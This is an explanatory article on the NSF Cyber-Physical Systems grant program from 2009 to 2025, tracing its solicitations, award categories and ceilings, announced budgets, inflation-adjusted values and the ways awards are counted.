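# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program: budgets, award categories and priorities since 2009

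## What the program funds and how its money is counted

The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program awards grants for research on machines and infrastructure in which computing and physical parts depend on each other. NSF held the first competition in 2009 and issued separate solicitations for the program until July 2025, when it moved CPS into a larger program for computing research.

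NSF opens a competition by publishing a solicitation, which sets the topics, permitted grant sizes and deadline, and states how much NSF expects to spend. The amount it later commits to universities can be quite different. The number of grants in a given year also depends on whether one counts research projects or individual awards.

### Cyber-physical systems

NSF's first solicitation for the program, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 08-611), defined its subject as the "tight conjoining of and coordination between computational and physical resources". NSF reused the title for later solicitations, so their numbers are a more reliable way to tell them apart. The definition was a little plainer by 2014, when NSF 14-542 described engineered systems that are built from computational algorithms and physical components and depend on the integration of the two.

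NSF's first examples of cyber-physical systems included autonomous collision avoidance. The car measures the distance to an obstacle, software determines whether to brake, and braking changes the car's speed and therefore the next measurement. Nobody can judge the software apart from the car, because a correct calculation that arrives half a second late may still end in a crash.

The electric grid is a much larger case, and NSF wrote in 2014 that small events that trip it "can escalate with surprising speed into widespread power failures". The agency used the example to argue that engineers lacked the science to design for such deep dependence between engineered systems and the natural world.

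NSF's last stand-alone solicitation, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 24-581, 2024), told proposers to explain how their system "closes the loop", meaning that it acts on the physical world as well as measuring it. NSF had set a similar limit for the first competition. Its *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions* excluded software for analyzing a purely physical system and work on the geometry of robot motion alone. A robotics proposal had to offer ideas that would also serve another sector, such as transportation or the power grid. In 2025, program officers Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter included people in the definition. Their *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program* describes continuous interaction among computation, the physical environment and human participants.

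### Why NSF started the program

In August 2007 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Leadership Under Challenge*, a review of federal research on networking and information technology. The review found too many small, short, low-risk projects. It named four areas that should receive disproportionately larger increases as new money became available. It listed computing systems connected with the physical world first and asked for a federal plan for them. A later document from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research in this field, quotes PCAST as also recommending that agencies strengthen or create programs that cross disciplinary boundaries.

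NSF presented the CPS program as consistent with the PCAST report, but in its answers to proposers it also traced the program to a series of studies and workshops held by NSF and other agencies. The earliest workshop on its list, on software for medical devices, took place in June 2005, more than two years before PCAST reported. Others covered aviation software, networked industrial control and cars. The PCAST report seems to have added support for an effort that was already under way.

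NSF's directorates for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) and Engineering (ENG), two of the agency's main subject divisions, founded and funded the program together. The split between their disciplines was part of the problem the program addressed. NSF wrote in NSF 08-611 that computer science builds on discrete mathematics, which deals with separate steps and states, while engineering relies mainly on continuous mathematics, which describes smoothly changing quantities such as speed or pressure. Designers therefore developed the software and the machinery separately, with different tools, and left wide safety margins between them.

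That practice made it expensive to certify that the whole system was safe enough to use. NSF argued that without a theory covering both halves, designers could not guarantee safety in advance and had to rely on extensive testing, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew. The agency said certification accounted for more than half of total system cost, but gave no source for the figure. In 2014, after five years of grants, NSF reported tremendous progress in the technology but still wrote that "we do not yet have a mature science" for engineering systems that people can rely on with high confidence.

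### From solicitation to payment

For the 2009 competition, NSF announced about $30 million, set a deadline of February 27 and held an information day for prospective applicants in December 2008. Applicants could ask a program officer, the NSF scientist or engineer who manages the competition, whether an idea suited the program, but they could not discuss the idea's scientific merit.

A university submits a proposal on behalf of its faculty and names a principal investigator to lead the work. In 2009, nobody could take part in more than two proposals. Each team had to choose one of three award categories and keep its budget under that category's ceiling. NSF expected a grant in the smallest category to cover, at most, roughly one or two investigators' summer pay, one or two graduate students, and their research costs for three years.

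A program officer read each proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts, some of whom met as a panel. They applied the two criteria NSF uses for all its grants, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). For CPS, they also considered whether the proposal took an integrated approach to the cyber and physical sides. NSF promised panels with expertise in both computer science and engineering, and it did not rule out having applicants in one category review proposals in another.

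Reviewers advise the program officer, who then recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. If a proposal is recommended for an award, the Division of Grants and Agreements reviews its business and financial aspects. Only a Grants and Agreements Officer can commit NSF's money, and NSF warned that a university that hires staff because of an encouraging talk with a program officer does so at its own risk.

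*Chapter VI* of NSF's grant rules, which covers awards, lets the university spend up to the stated amount between a start date and an end date. The university draws the money down instead of receiving it all when the award is signed. The investigator reports to NSF every year. If the work runs late, the university can usually extend a grant once, by up to 12 months, without receiving any more money. A three-year grant may therefore remain active for four years.

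NSF has since loosened the timetable. Under NSF 24-581, it accepted proposals in the two smaller categories at any time of year, and the current solicitation has two target dates a year instead of deadlines. The order of review, recommendation and commitment has not changed.

### Announced money and obligated money

Anticipated funding is the amount that NSF, when it publishes a solicitation, expects to spend on the competition. This amount always depends on the available budget, and NSF usually states that it also depends on receiving enough good proposals. NSF anticipated $35 million for fiscal year 2014 and $30.07 million for fiscal year 2024. Obligated funding is the money that NSF has legally committed to awards, and it appears afterwards in the agency's award records.

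NSF announced about $30 million for the first competition, but its *CPS* (2010), a set of slides on the program's first year, puts the awards at $45 million. The slides attribute $15.8 million of that to the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus law of 2009. Without the stimulus money, the total is $29.2 million, close to the forecast.

The estimated number of awards is also a forecast, normally given as a range, such as 30 to 40 in 2009 or 20 to 31 in 2024. A ceiling limits what one proposal may request, but NSF can award less. In 2009 the agency allowed up to $200,000 a year in the smallest category but expected most awards to stay within $150,000 a year. Multiplying the ceilings by the expected number of awards therefore doesn't give the program's budget. For 2024 NSF expected about 15 awards with a ceiling of $600,000, 15 with a ceiling of $1.2 million and one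 with a ceiling of $7 million. If all had received the maximum, they would have cost $34 million, about $4 million more than the budget NSF had announced.

NSF has stated some award limits per year and others for the whole grant, so the figures can't be compared directly. The $200,000 limit of 2009 applied to each of up to three years, allowing $600,000 in all. In 2024 NSF limited grants in its smallest category to $600,000 in total. The two limits are equal before adjusting for inflation.

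NSF gives no separate forecast for CPS under the present program. In *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), numbered NSF 25-543, the agency anticipates up to $280 million a year and 400 to 600 awards across 11 programs, including CPS. Dividing the total by 11 would only be a guess at the amount that goes to CPS, which can be determined only from award records.

### Fiscal years, grant types and partner money

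The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so one solicitation can span two budgets. NSF 14-542 had one submission window in May and June 2014 and another in December 2014, after fiscal year 2015 had begun. Its $35 million forecast covered only fiscal year 2014. For the 2024 solicitation, NSF gave a figure for fiscal year 2024, but the window for the largest projects closed on September 3, 2024, 27 days before that fiscal year ended. Review could take up to six months, so awards from that window would normally have fallen in fiscal year 2025.

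The type of grant also affects the year in which its money is counted. With a standard grant, according to NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants*, the agency agrees to a set level of support for a set period and states no intention of adding more. With a continuing grant, it agrees to support an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to continue if money is available and the results justify it. A three-year, $900,000 project normally adds the full $900,000 to the first year's obligations as a standard grant, but $300,000 to each year's obligations as a continuing grant funded in equal parts. If all new projects were like this one and NSF switched them from standard to continuing grants, obligations for new grants would fall by two-thirds that year, even though the agency had started the same amount of research.

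Later payments on a continuing grant are fairly safe but not guaranteed. A program officer releases each one after approving the annual report, and NSF can reduce it if budgets tighten, though it says this is rare. NSF can also add a supplement to an existing grant. The recorded amount of an award may therefore grow for years after the original competition, so totals can differ depending on when someone checks the records.

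Other federal agencies have joined the program since its early years, and their money reaches universities by two routes. The Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation transfer funds to NSF, which makes the awards, so NSF's records can include money that Congress gave to another department. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture, part of the Department of Agriculture, makes its own awards, so a tally of NSF awards would miss them even though they go through the same competition and review panels. The institute anticipated $4 million for CPS in fiscal year 2024, and NSF did not specify whether its own figure of $30.07 million included that amount.

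### One project, three awards

Universities can propose a joint project in two ways. One university can submit the proposal, receive the whole grant and pay the others as subcontractors. Or each can submit its own proposal as part of a linked set and, if NSF funds the set, receive its own award. The ceiling applies to the set's combined budget, so splitting a project does not raise the limit.

Suppose NSF funds only two projects in a year. One university receives $600,000 for the first. Three universities share the second through linked awards of $500,000, $400,000 and $300,000.

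| What one counts | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 2 | $1.8 million | $900,000 |
| Awards | 4 | $1.8 million | $450,000 |

The total is unchanged, but the average award is half the size of the average project. If the three universities had submitted a single proposal with subcontracts, the records would contain two awards averaging $900,000 for the same people doing the same work. A fall in average award size over time may therefore mean only that more teams submitted linked proposals.

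NSF reported that the 642 proposals it received in 2009 represented only 527 projects. That year, teams could submit linked sets of proposals in the two smaller categories, but a project in the largest category had to be submitted as one proposal from a lead university. Comparing average awards across categories would therefore understate the size of projects in the two smaller ones.

NSF has had linked awards for the same project include the words "Collaborative Research" in their titles, and in 2009 it prescribed a common format for those titles. Anyone using award records can therefore find the total funding for a project split across linked awards by grouping matching titles and adding up the amounts. A single award with subcontracts already shows the project's total, but its record credits the entire sum to the lead university, including whatever that university passes on to its partners.

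## Award categories and the size of grants

Each team applied under an award category, which determined its maximum budget, the maximum length of the project and the requirements for the proposal. NSF revised the categories repeatedly between 2009 and 2024. The lowest budget limit was $600,000 in both years, while the middle limit fell from $1.5 million to $1.2 million and the highest rose from $5 million to $7 million.

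### Ceilings and durations

NSF limited the amount of a grant per year in the program's first three competitions, and the total amount from 2012 on. Multiplying each yearly limit by the longest permitted duration gives a total that can be compared with the later limits.

| Solicitation | Lowest category | Middle category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 08-611 (2009) | Small: $600,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1.5 million, up to 3 years | Large: $5 million, up to 5 years |
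| NSF 10-515 (2010) | Small: $600,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1.5 million, up to 3 years | Large: $5 million, up to 5 years |
| NSF 11-516 (2011) | None | Medium: $2 million, 3 to 4 years | Large: $5 million, up to 5 years |
| NSF 12-520 (2012) | Breakthrough: $750,000, up to 3 years | Synergy: $2 million, 3 to 4 years | Frontier: $10 million, 4 to 5 years |
| NSF 13-502 (2013) | Breakthrough: $500,000, up to 3 years | Synergy: $1 million, 3 to 4 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
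| NSF 17-529 (2017) | Small: $500,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1 million, up to 4 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
| NSF 18-538 (2018) | Small: $500,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1 million, up to 3 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
| NSF 19-553 (2019) | Small: $500,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1.2 million, up to 3 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
| NSF 20-563 (2020) | Small: not accepted | Medium: $1.2 million, up to 3 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
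| NSF 21-551 (2021) | Small: $500,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1.2 million, up to 3 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |
| NSF 24-581 (2024) | Small: $600,000, up to 3 years | Medium: $1.2 million, up to 3 years | Frontier: $7 million, 4 to 5 years |

NSF issued three more solicitations between those of 2013 and 2017 (NSF 14-542, NSF 15-541 and NSF 16-549), all of which kept the category names Breakthrough, Synergy and Frontier. The maximum grant size in each category was the same in 2013 and 2017. NSF spelled the top category "Frontiers" in 2012 and 2013.

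### Small, Medium and Large

In the first competition, the categories differed mainly in team size. NSF described Small projects as the work of an individual or a small team, and Medium projects as that of one or more principal investigators with students or postdoctoral researchers. Large projects brought together several investigators from one or more disciplines to work on a connected set of research problems.

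NSF told proposers that a Medium grant would roughly cover summer pay for two or three investigators, three graduate students, one or two senior staff such as postdoctoral researchers, and their research costs for three years. That is two to three times as many people as on a Small grant, in line with a funding ceiling two and a half times as high. NSF also expected a Medium team to achieve clearly more together than its members could separately. Any team could budget for equipment, but NSF would not fund a proposal whose main purpose was to buy it.

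In 2009, NSF also offered one award outside the three categories, to set up the CPS Virtual Organization, a body meant to connect researchers in the field with one another and with industry. The award was worth up to $200,000 a year for up to five years, or $1 million in all. NSF stopped inviting proposals for it in 2010.

NSF kept the three categories and their limits for the second competition. It again expected most Small awards to stay within $150,000 a year, or $450,000 over three years. A Large proposal needed an education and outreach plan as well as a management plan of up to five pages. The management plan had to name the person responsible for carrying it out and state how much of the budget would go to administration.

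In 2011 NSF dropped the Small category and gave Medium projects a minimum budget. A Medium team now needed at least two principal investigators and had to request between $300,000 and $500,000 a year for three or four years. The smallest Medium grant was therefore $900,000, 50% more than the largest Small grant of the year before. Large projects also required several investigators, and now several universities, so a researcher working alone could no longer apply.

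The team also had to combine at least two of the field's core subjects, such as control, communications, cybersecurity and embedded software. NSF required four-year projects to use a prototype or a testbed (a setup for trying out research under realistic conditions) and encouraged three-year projects to do the same. It expected to fund at most one Large project.

NSF did not explain why it had eliminated the Small category, though the change fits PCAST's 2007 complaint about too many small, short, low-risk projects. The announced budget stayed at about $30 million, but the expected number of awards fell from 30–40 to 20–30.

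### Foundations was a theme

From 2009 to 2011, every proposal had an award category and at least one of three research themes: Foundations; Methods and Tools; and Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems. Foundations covered the principles, models and algorithms needed to analyze and design cyber-physical systems. This theme had no funding limit or duration of its own. Teams could propose Foundations research as a Small, Medium or Large project in 2009 and 2010, but only as a Medium or Large project in 2011.

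NSF told applicants to begin a proposal's title with "CPS", followed by the project type, and to identify the theme in the project summary and description. Award titles can therefore be used to find projects of a given type, such as Medium, but not projects under a given theme, such as Foundations. Interpreting the "Medium" label also requires knowing the year, because the ceiling was $1.5 million in 2010, $2 million in 2011 and $1 million in 2017.

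The word "Foundations" reappeared in 2025 in the name that Dubey and colleagues used for the whole program.

### Breakthrough, Synergy and Frontier

In 2012, NSF replaced its Medium and Large award categories with three new ones. It said the new descriptions were meant to emphasize differences in research goals "rather than size of budget".

A Breakthrough project had to promise a major advance in the fundamentals of the field that would open a new direction of research. Applicants had to add a second page to the usual project summary, describing the expected breakthrough in technical detail. The category again made room for smaller projects, with a maximum of $750,000 and no minimum.

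A Synergy project had to pursue a clear goal shared by several disciplines, and the proposal had to explain what the collaboration would add. For each discipline the team said it was integrating, NSF wanted a member with relevant expertise who would make a real contribution. Synergy budgets ran from $750,001 to $2 million. Projects lasting more than three years had to include experiments on an actual cyber-physical system.

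Frontier projects were for critical challenges that a set of smaller projects could not meet. The team had to justify the scale of the investment, test its theory in a prototype or testbed, experiment on an actual system and plan how to share the results. It also had to involve potential users in a plan for putting the work into practice. The proposal came with separate education and management plans of up to three pages each. NSF now allowed universities to submit linked proposals in every category, including the largest.

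Frontier grants started at $1.2 million and Synergy grants went up to $2 million, so a four-year, $1.5 million project could fit either category. It belonged in Synergy if it aimed to integrate several disciplines, and in Frontier if it aimed to solve a problem too large for separate grants.

### The 2013 cut

The 2012 solicitation listed submission windows for 2013 and 2014, but NSF replaced it in time for the 2013 competition. Its award ceilings of $750,000, $2 million and $10 million therefore applied to only one competition. NSF lowered them to $500,000, $1 million and $7 million.

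The old ceilings had been high for the money available. In 2012 NSF expected to fund up to 10 Breakthrough, 20 Synergy and two Frontier projects. If every project had received the maximum, the Breakthrough grants would have cost $7.5 million, the Synergy grants $40 million and the Frontier grants $20 million. The total of $67.5 million was more than twice the $31.5 million NSF had announced.

NSF kept the same maximum number of awards in each category for 2013. At the new ceilings on award size, these would total $39 million: $5 million for Breakthrough, $20 million for Synergy and $14 million for Frontier. NSF had announced $32 million. The lower Synergy ceiling accounted for $20 million of the $28.5 million reduction in the maximum total.

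NSF could make fewer or smaller awards, or spread their cost over several years with continuing grants, so the 2012 gap does not show that it had promised more than it could pay.

NSF gave no reason for the cut in its revision notes. It called the year's revisions minor and wrote only that it had revised the funding ranges for all categories. NSF may have wanted to bring requests closer to the budget, but this is an inference from the figures.

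The new ranges also ended the overlap between categories. Synergy now began one dollar above the Breakthrough maximum, and Frontier one dollar above the Synergy maximum. NSF still described the categories by their goals, but a team's budget once again determined which one it could apply under.

NSF narrowed the Breakthrough category to research that bridged computing, communication and control. Applicants had to replace the second summary page with a statement of up to one page arguing that success would significantly change the field. NSF also raised the limit for Synergy and Frontier project descriptions to 20 pages, although Synergy teams could request only half as much money as before.

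### Small and Medium return

In 2017 NSF replaced Breakthrough with Small and Synergy with Medium, and wrote that the intent of each category was similar. The ceilings were the same as in 2013. The new Small category had more in common with Breakthrough than with the Small category of 2009, since applicants still had to identify a major advance and submit the one-page statement about its effect on the field. Medium projects still needed a goal that required several disciplines. The only change in duration was that Medium projects, unlike Synergy projects, did not have to last at least three years.

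The National Institutes of Health, one of the program's partner agencies, kept the older definitions almost word for word. According to NSF's 2018 solicitation, the institutes wanted Small projects with "the potential to change the field" and new ways to bridge computing, communication and control, which had been the terms of the 2013 Breakthrough category. The institutes also set a lower limit for Small projects, about $100,000 a year before overhead.

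NSF's test for the lowest category became less demanding between 2013 and 2018. In 2013 a Breakthrough team had to argue that its work would "significantly change" the field, and by 2017 a Small team had to argue that it would "significantly impact" the field. In 2018 NSF dropped the separate statement and asked teams to describe in the proposal how success would "influence" the field. A modest project could meet the later wording more easily, though it is hard to know whether reviewers applied a lower standard as a result.

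NSF tightened the requirements for the two larger categories, Medium and Frontier, in 2018. It shortened the maximum duration of a Medium project from four years to three, so a team could no longer spread $1 million over four years. Medium teams also had to test their theory in a prototype or testbed, as Frontier teams already did. Frontier teams had to make concrete plans to share results, testbeds or other products, rather than only post slides from meetings. They also had to prepare students for careers in the field and take practical steps to increase the participation of underrepresented groups in computing.

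Proposals of every size now had to include an evaluation or experimentation plan with measures of success, and a plan for managing the project and making the collaboration work.

### Higher ceilings and open submission

In 2019, NSF raised the maximum for Medium projects to $1.2 million and raised the Frontier minimum to match. Over three years, the new maximum averaged $400,000 a year, still less than the $500,000 a year available to Medium projects in 2009. Medium teams also needed an approved plan for broadening participation before they could receive an award. NSF announced the new ranges without explaining them, as it had with the 2013 cut.

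NSF also separated the submission dates. Small and Medium teams applied in April 2019 and Frontier teams in September.

NSF held no Small competition in fiscal year 2020. The solicitation still described the category and its $500,000 ceiling, but NSF accepted only Medium and Frontier proposals. The Medium window closed on June 22, 2020, and the Frontier deadline was December 2, about two months into fiscal year 2021. NSF expected to make 10 to 15 awards for 2020, compared with the 35 to 45 it had expected the year before. It did not explicitly say why it left out Small projects, but it said it planned to accept Small and Medium proposals without a deadline starting in fiscal year 2021.

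That change came with NSF 21-551, under which NSF accepted Small and Medium proposals at any time, while Frontier proposals still had a set submission window. To fit the new schedule, NSF changed its limit of two proposals per person, which had applied to each competition, to cover any continuous 12-month period and all three categories. If a proposal put even one senior team member over the limit, NSF would return it without review.

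NSF also warned that its partner agencies did not usually consider Frontier projects. A team seeking a grant that large had to show a strong focus on the program's core research areas, particularly those closest to CISE's work.

The award ceilings fitted the budget more closely by fiscal year 2021, when NSF expected to fund about 15 Small projects, 15 Medium projects and one Frontier project. Funding them all at their ceilings would have cost $32.5 million, and NSF had announced a budget of $32.4 million. Compared with 2013, NSF planned for more projects in the lowest category, fewer in the middle one and one fewer Frontier grant.

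In 2024 NSF raised the maximum Small award from $500,000 to $600,000 and the minimum Medium award to $600,001. It also replaced open-ended submission of Small and Medium proposals with an annual window from June 1 to May 31, so teams could still apply on any date.

NSF restricted medical and health projects to the Small category, so a team developing a medical device could request no more than $600,000 from the CPS program. NSF directed Medium-sized health proposals to a separate program for smart health research. It also stopped accepting requests for extra Transition to Practice money in original proposals and offered that money only as a supplement to existing grants.

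### CPS under Future CoRe

NSF 24-581 was the last solicitation devoted to CPS alone. NSF has archived it and lists NSF 25-543, the 2025 Future CoRe solicitation, as the latest version. Future CoRe's budget limits and project requirements therefore apply to all new applications, including those to continue work begun under an older category.

NSF forecasts up to $280 million a year and 400 to 600 awards for the 11 Future CoRe programs combined, which gives only a rough idea of grant size. If the number of awards is also a yearly figure, the average would be between about $467,000 and $700,000. NSF's 2024 forecast for CPS alone implied an average of roughly $970,000 to $1.5 million. The other 10 programs may make many smaller awards, so the lower average does not mean that NSF has cut CPS grants by half.

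## Yearly budgets and the number of awards

NSF announced about $30 million for the first CPS competition in 2009 and $30.07 million for the one in 2024. In most years between, it forecast between $29.5 million and $35 million, but the forecast rose to $51.5 million in 2019 and fell to $17 million in 2020. Consumer prices rose 46% from 2009 to 2024, so the 2024 budget was worth about a third less than the 2009 budget.

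### Anticipated funding

The table shows how much NSF expected to spend on each competition. The last column shows each forecast in 2024 dollars, adjusted using the annual average US Consumer Price Index, which was 214.5 in 2009 and 313.7 in 2024.

| Fiscal year | Solicitation | Anticipated funding | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | NSF 08-611 | $30 million | $43.9 million |
| 2010 | NSF 10-515 | $30 million | $43.2 million |
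| 2011 | NSF 11-516 | $30 million | $41.8 million |
| 2012 | NSF 12-520 | $31.5 million | $43.0 million |
| 2013 | NSF 13-502 | $32 million | $43.1 million |
| 2014 | NSF 14-542 | $35 million | $46.4 million |
| 2015 | NSF 15-541 | $34 million | $45.0 million |
| 2016 | NSF 16-549 | $34 million | $44.4 million |
| 2017 | NSF 17-529 | $31.5 million | $40.3 million |
| 2018 | NSF 18-538 | $29.5 million | $36.9 million |
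| 2019 | NSF 19-553 | $51.5 million | $63.2 million |
| 2020 | NSF 20-563 | $17 million | $20.6 million |
| 2021 | NSF 21-551 | $32.4 million | $37.5 million |
| 2024 | NSF 24-581 | $30.07 million | $30.1 million |
| 2025 | NSF 25-543 | No separate CPS figure | |

When NSF opened the program, it expected to have between $20 million and $30 million for each later competition. Nine of its 13 later budget forecasts exceeded $30 million, and only the one for 2020 was below $20 million.

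The gap after 2021 arose because NSF kept NSF 21-551 in use for several years. A later version of the document set a Frontier window for June 2023, but NSF's $32.4 million forecast was for fiscal year 2021 only and does not cover 2022 or 2023.

The 2024 listing on Grants.gov, the federal government's site for grant announcements, is titled *Cyber-Physical Systems* and gives program funding of $30,070,000 and 31 expected awards. Its opportunity number, 24-581, shows that it describes the same competition as the solicitation, so adding the two amounts would count the money twice.

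### Expected awards

Dividing the anticipated funding by the expected number of awards gives a rough idea of the grant size NSF intended. The highest number of awards gives the lowest average.

| Fiscal year | Expected awards | Implied average |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30–40 | $0.75–1.00 million |
| 2010 | 30–40 | $0.75–1.00 million |
| 2011 | 20–30 | $1.00–1.50 million |
| 2012 | 20–30 | $1.05–1.58 million |
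| 2013 | 20–32 | $1.00–1.60 million |
| 2015 | 20–32 | $1.06–1.70 million |
| 2018 | 20–32 | $0.92–1.48 million |
| 2019 | 35–45 | $1.14–1.47 million |
| 2020 | 10–15 | $1.13–1.70 million |
| 2021 | 20–30 | $1.08–1.62 million |
| 2024 | 20–31 | $0.97–1.50 million |

The average award rose in 2011, when NSF dropped the Small category, and stayed above its earlier level after smaller grants returned in 2012. NSF planned for relatively few of these smaller grants. In 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2018, it expected about 10 projects in the lowest category, 20 in the middle one and two Frontier projects. By 2021, it expected as many Small projects as Medium ones.

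These counts are approximate. In 2012, NSF allowed for up to 32 projects across the three categories but stated a range of 20 to 30 awards. The 2021 figures also differ, with about 31 projects but at most 30 awards.

NSF's budget did not always cover the planned mix of awards at their maximum sizes. In 2018, 10 Small and 20 Medium grants at their ceilings would have cost $25 million, leaving $4.5 million of the budget for two Frontier projects, each of which could request up to $7 million. The planned mix and ceilings were the same in 2015, but NSF had $34 million that year, which would have left $9 million for the Frontier projects.

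### The 2009 competition

NSF expected to make 30 to 40 awards in the program's first competition. It funded 58 research projects, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010), NSF's slides on the program's first year.

| Category | Projects proposed | Projects funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 248 | 30 | 12.1% |
| Medium | 249 | 26 | 10.4% |
| Large | 29 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Total | 526 | 58 | 11.0% |

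NSF reports a total of 527 projects, one more than the sum of the three categories. The extra project may be the CPS Virtual Organization, which NSF awarded to Vanderbilt University outside the three categories.

The awards totaled $45 million, or about $776,000 for each of the 58 research projects. Counting the Virtual Organization as a 59th project lowers the average to about $763,000. The average per award in NSF's records is probably lower still, because linked awards divide one project's funding. NSF received 642 proposals for 527 projects. At the same rate, the 58 funded projects would appear as about 71 awards averaging roughly $640,000.

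Applicants had asked for $580 million, so NSF granted less than 8% of the money requested while funding 11% of the projects. Part of the difference arose because Large projects were funded less often than Small ones. That can't explain all of it, because the requests came to about 87% of the maximum allowed under the ceilings, while the awards came to about 67% of the maximum for the funded projects. NSF may have cut budgets or chosen cheaper proposals. Or the $45 million may include only the first payments on some continuing grants, in which case the average understates what the projects eventually received.

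The economic stimulus probably explains why NSF funded so many more projects than it had planned. It supplied $15.8 million, or 35% of the total. If the projects it funded were of average size, the remaining $29.2 million would have paid for about 38 projects, within the original forecast of 30 to 40, and the success rate would have been about 7%.

NSF also thought the stimulus had attracted proposals, saying it "pushed over the edge" a field with pent-up demand. The agency had spent years holding workshops, running a smaller program on embedded systems and promoting the subject at conferences. A core team of seven program officers handled the proposals with help from at least 17 colleagues elsewhere in the agency, as well as the outside reviewers.

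NSF grouped the funded work under health and medicine, energy and the environment, transportation, new system science, and platforms. A Johns Hopkins University team received a Medium grant to model and teach the "language of surgery". Another went to a University of California, Berkeley, team working on controlling synthetic and cyborg insects. A Small grant at the California Institute of Technology supported research on designing control systems that use slow computing. Claire Tomlin at Berkeley led ActionWebs, one of the two Large projects. The slides list ActionWebs under both transportation and new system science, so adding the group totals together would count some projects twice.

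NSF expected no stimulus money for 2010. The solicitation announced about $30 million, and the slides, presented in April 2010, gave a planned total of up to about $30–34 million. At the 2009 average per project, that range would pay for 39 to 44 projects, a quarter to a third fewer than in 2009. The 2009 results are therefore a poor guide to how many projects the program could support in a normal year.

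### What inflation did to the budget and the ceilings

Until 2016 the forecasts roughly kept up with prices, each worth between $41.8 million and $46.4 million in 2024 dollars. Their real value began to fall in 2017, when NSF lowered its forecast while prices kept rising. The 2021 forecast returned to a normal level in cash terms but was worth 15% less than the first budget. By 2024 the gap had reached 31%, and NSF would have needed $43.9 million to match the buying power of 2009.

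Inflation also affects how award ceilings compare across years. The following table shows the ceilings in 2024 dollars for 2009, 2021 and each year in which NSF changed them.

| Year | Lowest category | Middle category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $877,000 | $2.19 million | $7.31 million |
| 2011 | None | $2.79 million | $6.97 million |
| 2012 | $1.02 million | $2.73 million | $13.66 million |
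| 2013 | $673,000 | $1.35 million | $9.43 million |
| 2019 | $613,000 | $1.47 million | $8.59 million |
| 2021 | $579,000 | $1.39 million | $8.10 million |
| 2024 | $600,000 | $1.20 million | $7.00 million |

The ceiling for Small awards was $600,000 in both 2009 and 2024, a 32% decline after inflation. The Medium ceiling fell 45% after inflation. The highest ceiling rose from $5 million to $7 million, which did not quite keep up with inflation.

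In 2024, NSF raised the ceiling for Small awards from $500,000 to $600,000, which made up for only part of the value lost to inflation. Matching the ceiling's 2013 buying power would have required $673,000. The new ceiling had roughly the same buying power as $500,000 at the start of 2021, just before inflation sped up.

Inflation also reduced the value of grants that teams already held. A dollar bought about 14% less in 2024 than in 2021, so a university that won a fixed sum in 2021 could do less with the money left for the project's last year. Consumer prices are only a rough measure of this loss, because CPS grants pay mainly for salaries, students and research expenses, which may not rise at the same rate.

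### The jump in 2019 and the drop in 2020

NSF raised its forecast by 75% in 2019, from $29.5 million to $51.5 million, and then cut it by two-thirds in 2020. The 2019 solicitation does not explain the increase. NSF even described that year's revisions as minimal when explaining why applicants had only 60 days, instead of the usual 90, to prepare proposals after a government shutdown.

The higher ceiling for Medium projects explains little of the rise. NSF had expected to fund 20 Medium projects in 2018, and an extra $200,000 for each would have cost $4 million, but the total increase was $22 million. The higher ceiling also doesn't explain why NSF expected to make more awards.

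New contributors within NSF are a more plausible cause. In 2019 the agency listed two more of its directorates on the solicitation, one for education and human resources and the other for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. Both also appeared in the list of federal assistance programs that could fund the awards. In 2020 NSF listed neither. The two directorates may have added money in 2019 and withdrawn it in 2020, but NSF did not publish their shares. Their departure can't explain the whole drop, because they were also absent in 2021, when the forecast was back at $32.4 million.

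NSF labeled the whole $51.5 million as funding for fiscal year 2019, but the money for the Frontier awards probably came from the 2020 budget or a later one. NSF accepted Frontier proposals from September 12 to September 26, 2019, and the fiscal year ended four days later. It could hardly have reviewed those proposals and made awards before October.

If NSF had set aside $14 million for two Frontier projects at the $7 million ceiling, moving that sum to 2020 would leave $37.5 million for 2019 and raise 2020 to $31 million, both much closer to the program's usual budget. The number of projects is an assumption based on the two Frontier projects NSF had planned for the year before.

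The $17 million that NSF announced for 10 to 15 awards in 2020 seems to have covered only Medium projects, since NSF held no Small competition that year and the next Frontier deadline fell in fiscal year 2021. Fifteen Medium grants at the $1.2 million ceiling would have cost $18 million, close to the announced amount.

In 2020, NSF also began telling applicants to send proposals on computer-controlled manufacturing to a separate program. This probably had little effect on the CPS budget. It could have reduced demand for CPS grants, but NSF gave the same instruction in 2021, when the CPS forecast nearly doubled.

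Taken together, the 2019 and 2020 forecasts average $34.25 million and 22 to 30 awards a year, which would be ordinary for almost any other year of the program. NSF therefore probably mostly moved competitions between fiscal years, perhaps with some temporary money from the two extra directorates, and the program probably never grew and shrank as sharply as the forecasts suggest. NSF's obligations by fiscal year would show whether this is correct.

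### CPS money since 2025

NSF stopped publishing separate forecasts for CPS when it moved the program into Future CoRe. The program's 2024 budget of $30.07 million would be about 11% of the $280 million announced in NSF's 2025 solicitation, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*.

The engineering directorate (ENG) may no longer contribute to the main CPS budget. From 2009 to 2024, the CPS solicitations listed the federal assistance programs of both CISE and ENG, but for Future CoRe, NSF lists only the one for CISE. ENG could still share the cost of individual grants.

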